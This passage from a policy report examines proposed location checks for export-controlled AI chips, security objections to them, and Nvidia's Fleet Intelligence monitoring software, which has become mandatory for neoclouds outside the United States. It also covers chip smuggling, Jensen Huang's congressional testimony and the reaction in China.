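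CSET also considered which part of the system should sign the replies. Software is the cheapest option but the least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but nobody can add it to chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware, which Nvidia could update on existing chips. R Street calls this the least bad of the three.

The firmware option only works if the chip blocks a return to older firmware that lacks the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough. If so, a reliable system might have to wait for new chips.

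### Whether a location check is a backdoor

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, published its objection, written by Mark Dalton, on 13 November 2026. Dalton argues that a location check would create two new targets for attackers. One is the trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep data safe from outsiders. Giving it a network path would put the data at risk and, in his view, defeat that purpose entirely. The other is the network of landmark servers, which would connect to every tracked chip. Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic or interfere with the delays they measure.

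The Action Fund's earlier reply to Nvidia also applies to this objection. The Fund argued that a location check would use the same authenticated channels as Nvidia's existing attestation service. By that account, the chip would send a signed answer and accept no commands.

Which side is right depends on the design. In the IAPS outline, the machine's ordinary processor manages the network connection, and the GPU only receives a random number and returns a signature. Existing attestation works in much the same way. Dalton's claim that the check would defeat the purpose of the trusted execution environment does not fit this design, because the protected area gets no network connection of its own. The firmware accepts no commands, but it still has to read a number from outside, and mistakes in code that handles outside input are a common source of security flaws. A short, fixed-length number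 leaves little room for such mistakes, and independent experts could look for them if Nvidia published the code.

Dalton's objection is much stronger if firmware inside the protected area runs its own internet connection, or takes settings and updates from the landmark servers. A flaw in that firmware could expose the keys and customer data the area is supposed to guard. The Chip Security Act does not specify which design to use, so the risk would depend on what the Commerce Department and Nvidia decided.

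The point about servers partly applies even to the IAPS outline. IAPS acknowledges that firewalls usually block incoming pings and that owners would have to let them through. Anyone who took over a landmark server could then reach many data centers' outer defenses, though not the data inside the GPUs. Having the chip's machine open every connection would reduce this exposure. A hijacked server could also report false times, which is why Sheng and colleagues designed their method to tolerate some dishonest participants. Flooding the servers with traffic would interrupt the checks, but the chips would keep running.

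That last reassurance no longer holds if chips are automatically penalized for failing checks. IAPS raises the possibility that chips could slow down or deactivate if they fail verification, but only once thorough testing had shown the system to be accurate and secure. With such a penalty, an attack on the landmark servers could stop honest customers' chips, and whoever ran the servers would in effect have a kill switch. Reber's warning about a single point of failure would fully apply to such a system.

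A location check that Nvidia documents openly and that only returns a signature is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Buyers who distrust the United States would still have reason to ask for the code and look for accidental flaws.

### What the method can miss

The check depends on the chip's key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key, after which a valid signature would no longer prove that the chip had answered. They propose identifying GPUs by small physical differences, and their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay also got 100% with a similar idea, but they were distinguishing two different chip models, which is easier than telling apart thousands of chips of the same model.

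A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore detects little during shipping and storage, when much smuggling takes place. A smuggled chip can also work in China without ever responding. The missing response is then the only clue, and it is useful only if someone keeps a list of the chips that should be responding and follows up on those that don't. The registry that IAPS proposes would provide this list, and owners would have to report when they resell or retire a chip. Repairs and network failures would also stop chips from responding, so no response from a whole data center would be far more informative than no response from one GPU.

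Some older chips under export control lack a trusted execution environment, and for the oldest chips, inspections may be the only reliable option. Protection varies among chips that have one. TechInformed notes that Nvidia's Blackwell generation has stronger attestation than the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Location is also hard to verify near a restricted border. Seoul is only about 50 km from North Korea, so an estimate with an error of 100 km cannot show which side of the border a chip is on. IAPS suggests placing more landmark servers in such areas, or asking data centers there to install antennas for satellite signals that carry proof of their origin.

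## Nvidia's own tracking software, from optional to required

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring data-center GPUs. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the software as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products" for BIS audits, but gives no start date for the requirement. A year earlier Nvidia had introduced the same software as an optional maintenance tool, and most of the data it collects still concerns maintenance.

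### What Fleet Intelligence does

Data-center operators install a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. They create a token (a temporary password) in Nvidia's web dashboard, then run a command on the server that exchanges the token for login credentials. From then on, the agent sends data to a service on Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Usage* guide also gives a command to unenroll, which erases the credentials and stops the agent from sending data until the operator enrolls again.

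The software is free. In *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* (2026), which announced the software's general release in May, Nvidia said it was publishing the agent's source code so that customers could audit it. That promise covers the agent but not the cloud service that receives the data.

The agent reports each server's name and its public and private network addresses, along with the model, serial number and unique ID of every GPU. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists dozens of other items, from disk serial numbers to the time the machine last started. The agent also sends readings on temperature, clock speed, memory use and memory errors. By default, it sends its health data every minute. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its condition, so it should not reveal the models or data that customers process. But the readings show how hard each GPU is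 working, which some companies renting the GPUs might prefer to keep private.

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to confirm that a GPU is genuine, but only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Once a day by default, the GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The software also monitors the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but does not attest them. For those chips, it relies on the serial number reported by its agent, which runs on a server the operator controls. A dishonest operator could alter the agent to report the serial number of an H100 that had already gone to China. Hopper chips support attestation, so Nvidia could probably narrow this gap.

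How the software establishes location is much less clear. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the software would time communication between a customer's system and Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters said this would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation services, which is enough to estimate the country. Nvidia's installation and configuration guides for the agent describe no such measurement, and its table of machine data has no entry for signal delay, coordinates or country.

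The guides do mention two other clues to location, the server's public network address and its "compute zone". Anyone can look up the address in a database of where addresses are in use. The compute zone is a label for machines in the same data center, state or country. The operator writes this label, and Nvidia's *Inventory* page explains that the agent passes it to the service. A machine without a label appears as "Unassigned".

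A smuggler could fake both, since the operator can type any label and a relay in Malaysia can make traffic from Shenzhen seem to come from Malaysia. The agent has a standard setting for sending its traffic through an intermediate server, because many companies do this for ordinary security reasons. Timing the reply from a nearby server would expose the false location, but attestation alone would not, because a genuine chip in Shenzhen could sign its measurements and send them through the same relay.

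Nvidia could take that measurement at its own end. Enrollment already gives the agent an address for a nonce, a random number used once, so the exchange has some parts of a ping-based check. Nvidia may already time the exchange, as the Reuters report suggests, but outsiders can't tell from Nvidia's guides whether a reported location comes from signal timing, an address lookup or a label. Voltgrid News repeats a Tech Times warning that opponents with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

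### Who sees the data and who can switch off a chip

The operator sees the results in a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud and can download an inventory as a spreadsheet. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. BIS does not appear among the dashboard's users. Under the November announcement, customers would use the tool to answer BIS audits. Nvidia has not said whether BIS would receive data at other times.

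The software, as Nvidia documents it, cannot disable a GPU. The agent reads data but cannot change a GPU's settings, and the guide lists no command for stopping or slowing a chip. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not switch off a GPU even if the data showed it had reached China.

The operator, however, can switch off much of the tracking. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide lists settings that turn off attestation, the hourly inventory, or the machine information in each report. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page, sending data to a remote service is also optional, and the agent can write to a local file instead. That would suit a data center with no outside connection, but the operator could edit the file before an auditor saw it. These options make sense in a maintenance tool, but a tool that offers them can work against smuggling only if Nvidia notices when reports stop and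 responds. Nvidia has not said what would happen to a neocloud that declined to take part.

### How the option became a requirement

When Reuters first described the software, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that it would help operators monitor the "health and inventory" of their GPUs, but did not confirm that it could locate them. TechInformed, summarizing the same Reuters report, wrote that Nvidia had already demonstrated a location feature privately to customers.

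Nvidia then announced the service in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, calling it "opt-in" and "customer-installed" and presenting it as a way to save energy and catch failing parts early. Nvidia also stated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors." The August post had not mentioned tracking hardware. By adding this denial, Nvidia distinguished chips designed to report their location from software that customers choose to install.

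Participation became less voluntary in November 2026. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider could still refuse and give up partner status. The 30 November announcement extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States and did not limit it to official partners.

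Nvidia was under heavy political pressure by then. Huang had resigned and returned as chief executive within 11 days, after reports of a relationship with a technology executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, a suspicion Huang disputes. The executive's former employer is under US investigation for smuggling GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Huang was due to appear before Congress starting the next day. In the same announcement, Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to Huang and the board, and a team to assess the national security risks of products and customers. Bloomberg described the package as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia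 export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What the requirement covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no total for the chips in use, so the figure doesn't show what share is covered. The number is small compared with known chip shipments, since Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia also did not list the chip models covered or say whether neoclouds must enroll equipment they already own.

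The requirement could expose a cloud company that serves as a front for smuggling, because the company would have to show its chips running or explain why fewer were reporting than it had bought. The requirement does much less about shell companies, because those are not neoclouds. Chips that disappear between the factory and the data center never have the agent installed. Nvidia said it would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment, which could catch some of what the software misses.

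Nvidia announced the requirement together with a promise to apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rule worldwide. The rule, dated 19 November, requires licenses for five countries and for large data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS wants to stop companies from getting around its controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries," as Martin quotes the bureau. A Fleet Intelligence inventory could show how many GPUs a data center has, and so whether it is near the rule's threshold, but the agent's machine data do not include the name of the company renting them. A neocloud has to check its customers to find that out.

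Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance." He worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region." He was more willing to accept the tracking software, and said the company would promise to use it if that helped customers get approval for GPUs.

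### Feasibility and smuggling in Nvidia's public statements

Three months after Nvidia announced its monitoring service, the Semiconductor Industry Association sent a letter calling the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible." The association was writing for the whole industry, and other chip makers may have had less to build on. But for Nvidia, that description is hard to reconcile with the company's offer, by the end of November, of Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location for government audits.

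Representative Bill Foster is the only source for the report that Nvidia privately told him it could comply with the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to it. Foster has an interest in showing that the bill would work, but his claim is believable because Nvidia itself has described software-based location verification as feasible. But Fleet Intelligence does not prove that a secure worldwide system is feasible. Outsiders have not measured how accurately it locates chips, and its documented safeguards would not stop a determined smuggler.

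Nvidia changed its account of smuggling more than its account of the technology. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. Prosecutors then brought several cases over Nvidia products sent to China through other countries. On 1 June 2026 a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked Nvidia's general counsel and the chair of its audit committee whether the company's recent statements on diversion were accurate. The November announcement still referred only to "possible smuggling and diversion".

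Huang went further before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, testifying that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. These statements are compatible, since a reseller can smuggle chips that Nvidia sold legally. But Huang did abandon the claim of May 2025, which had made location checks look like a remedy for a problem that barely existed.

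Nvidia has been less direct about the Chip Security Act. In its November announcement, it supported legislation that would strengthen the legal basis for the remote-access rule. On smuggling, it wrote only that it looked forward to "working with Congress and the Administration", and it did not mention the act in the passage on Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia may hope that its own system will make the law seem unnecessary, or at least shape what the law requires, but the announcement does not show this.

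### How the requirement compares with the post

The table sets the principles in Reber's post beside the two stages of Fleet Intelligence.

| | Reber's post, August 2025 | Optional service, December 2025 | Requirement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or hardware | Opposes controls built into chips, accepts open software | Software with a published agent | Same software |
| Customer's knowledge | Essential | Customer installs the agent | Customer installs the agent |
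| Customer's consent | Essential | Customer may decline | Non-US neoclouds must take part |
| Power to disable chips | Opposes it | None | None announced |

Three of the four rows support Nvidia's claim to have kept its word. The company has not announced any change to its chips, a hidden access route or a remote shutdown. Nvidia advertises its tracking software and customers can inspect the software's agent, so Reber's warning that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025) does not apply to it. Reber never promised in the post that Nvidia would not ask where its chips were.

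The company's approach to consent has changed. Reber had distinguished "find my phone" from a kill switch partly because phone owners can decide whether to use it. A neocloud in Malaysia that refuses Fleet Intelligence now risks losing its supply of Nvidia chips, and few other companies could supply replacements. Nvidia might reply that sellers often set conditions and that a buyer who signs the contract has consented. By that standard, though, a buyer would also consent to a location check required by the Chip Security Act, because the law would be public and the buyer could shop elsewhere. Rudometkin's willingness to install the software in return for approval shows that this kind of consent is a practical decision and has little to do with wanting the software.

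A neocloud's customers complicate the knowledge row, because they use the GPUs too. In its announcement, Nvidia does not say whether anyone must tell them that the agent is running. Reber wrote of "user knowledge and consent", and "user" could mean the company that owns the server, the company renting it, or both.

Nvidia has therefore accepted most of the principle of location verification, which was the main point in its dispute with Congress. It has not given up the main point of its post, that nobody should build kill switches or secret access into chips. It now agrees that a seller may make foreign buyers report where their chips are, and that a US agency may use that information. It can still object to the government choosing the method, to new hardware, or to penalties that stop chips automatically. It also keeps more freedom than the bill would allow, since it can change or drop its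 own requirement at any time.

### Reaction in China

凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese technology article, appeared on the news portal Phoenix (ifeng) the day after the announcement. Its headline says that Nvidia is forcing overseas customers to install a GPU location tool and that 100,000 chips are already being monitored, but the text cautions readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for a GPS tracker built into the GPU or a remote shutdown system. This is a trade journalist's reading and does not indicate the view of the Chinese government, whose internet regulator had treated tracking itself as a security concern when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025.

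Nvidia's wording could bring that concern back. The requirement applies to "non-US Neocloud providers", with no stated exception for China, and BIS has considered licenses for H200-class chips there since January 2026. The requirement would seem to cover a Chinese neocloud that bought H200s legally. That company would have to run software that sends its GPUs' serial numbers and network addresses to an American company, for use in audits by an American agency.
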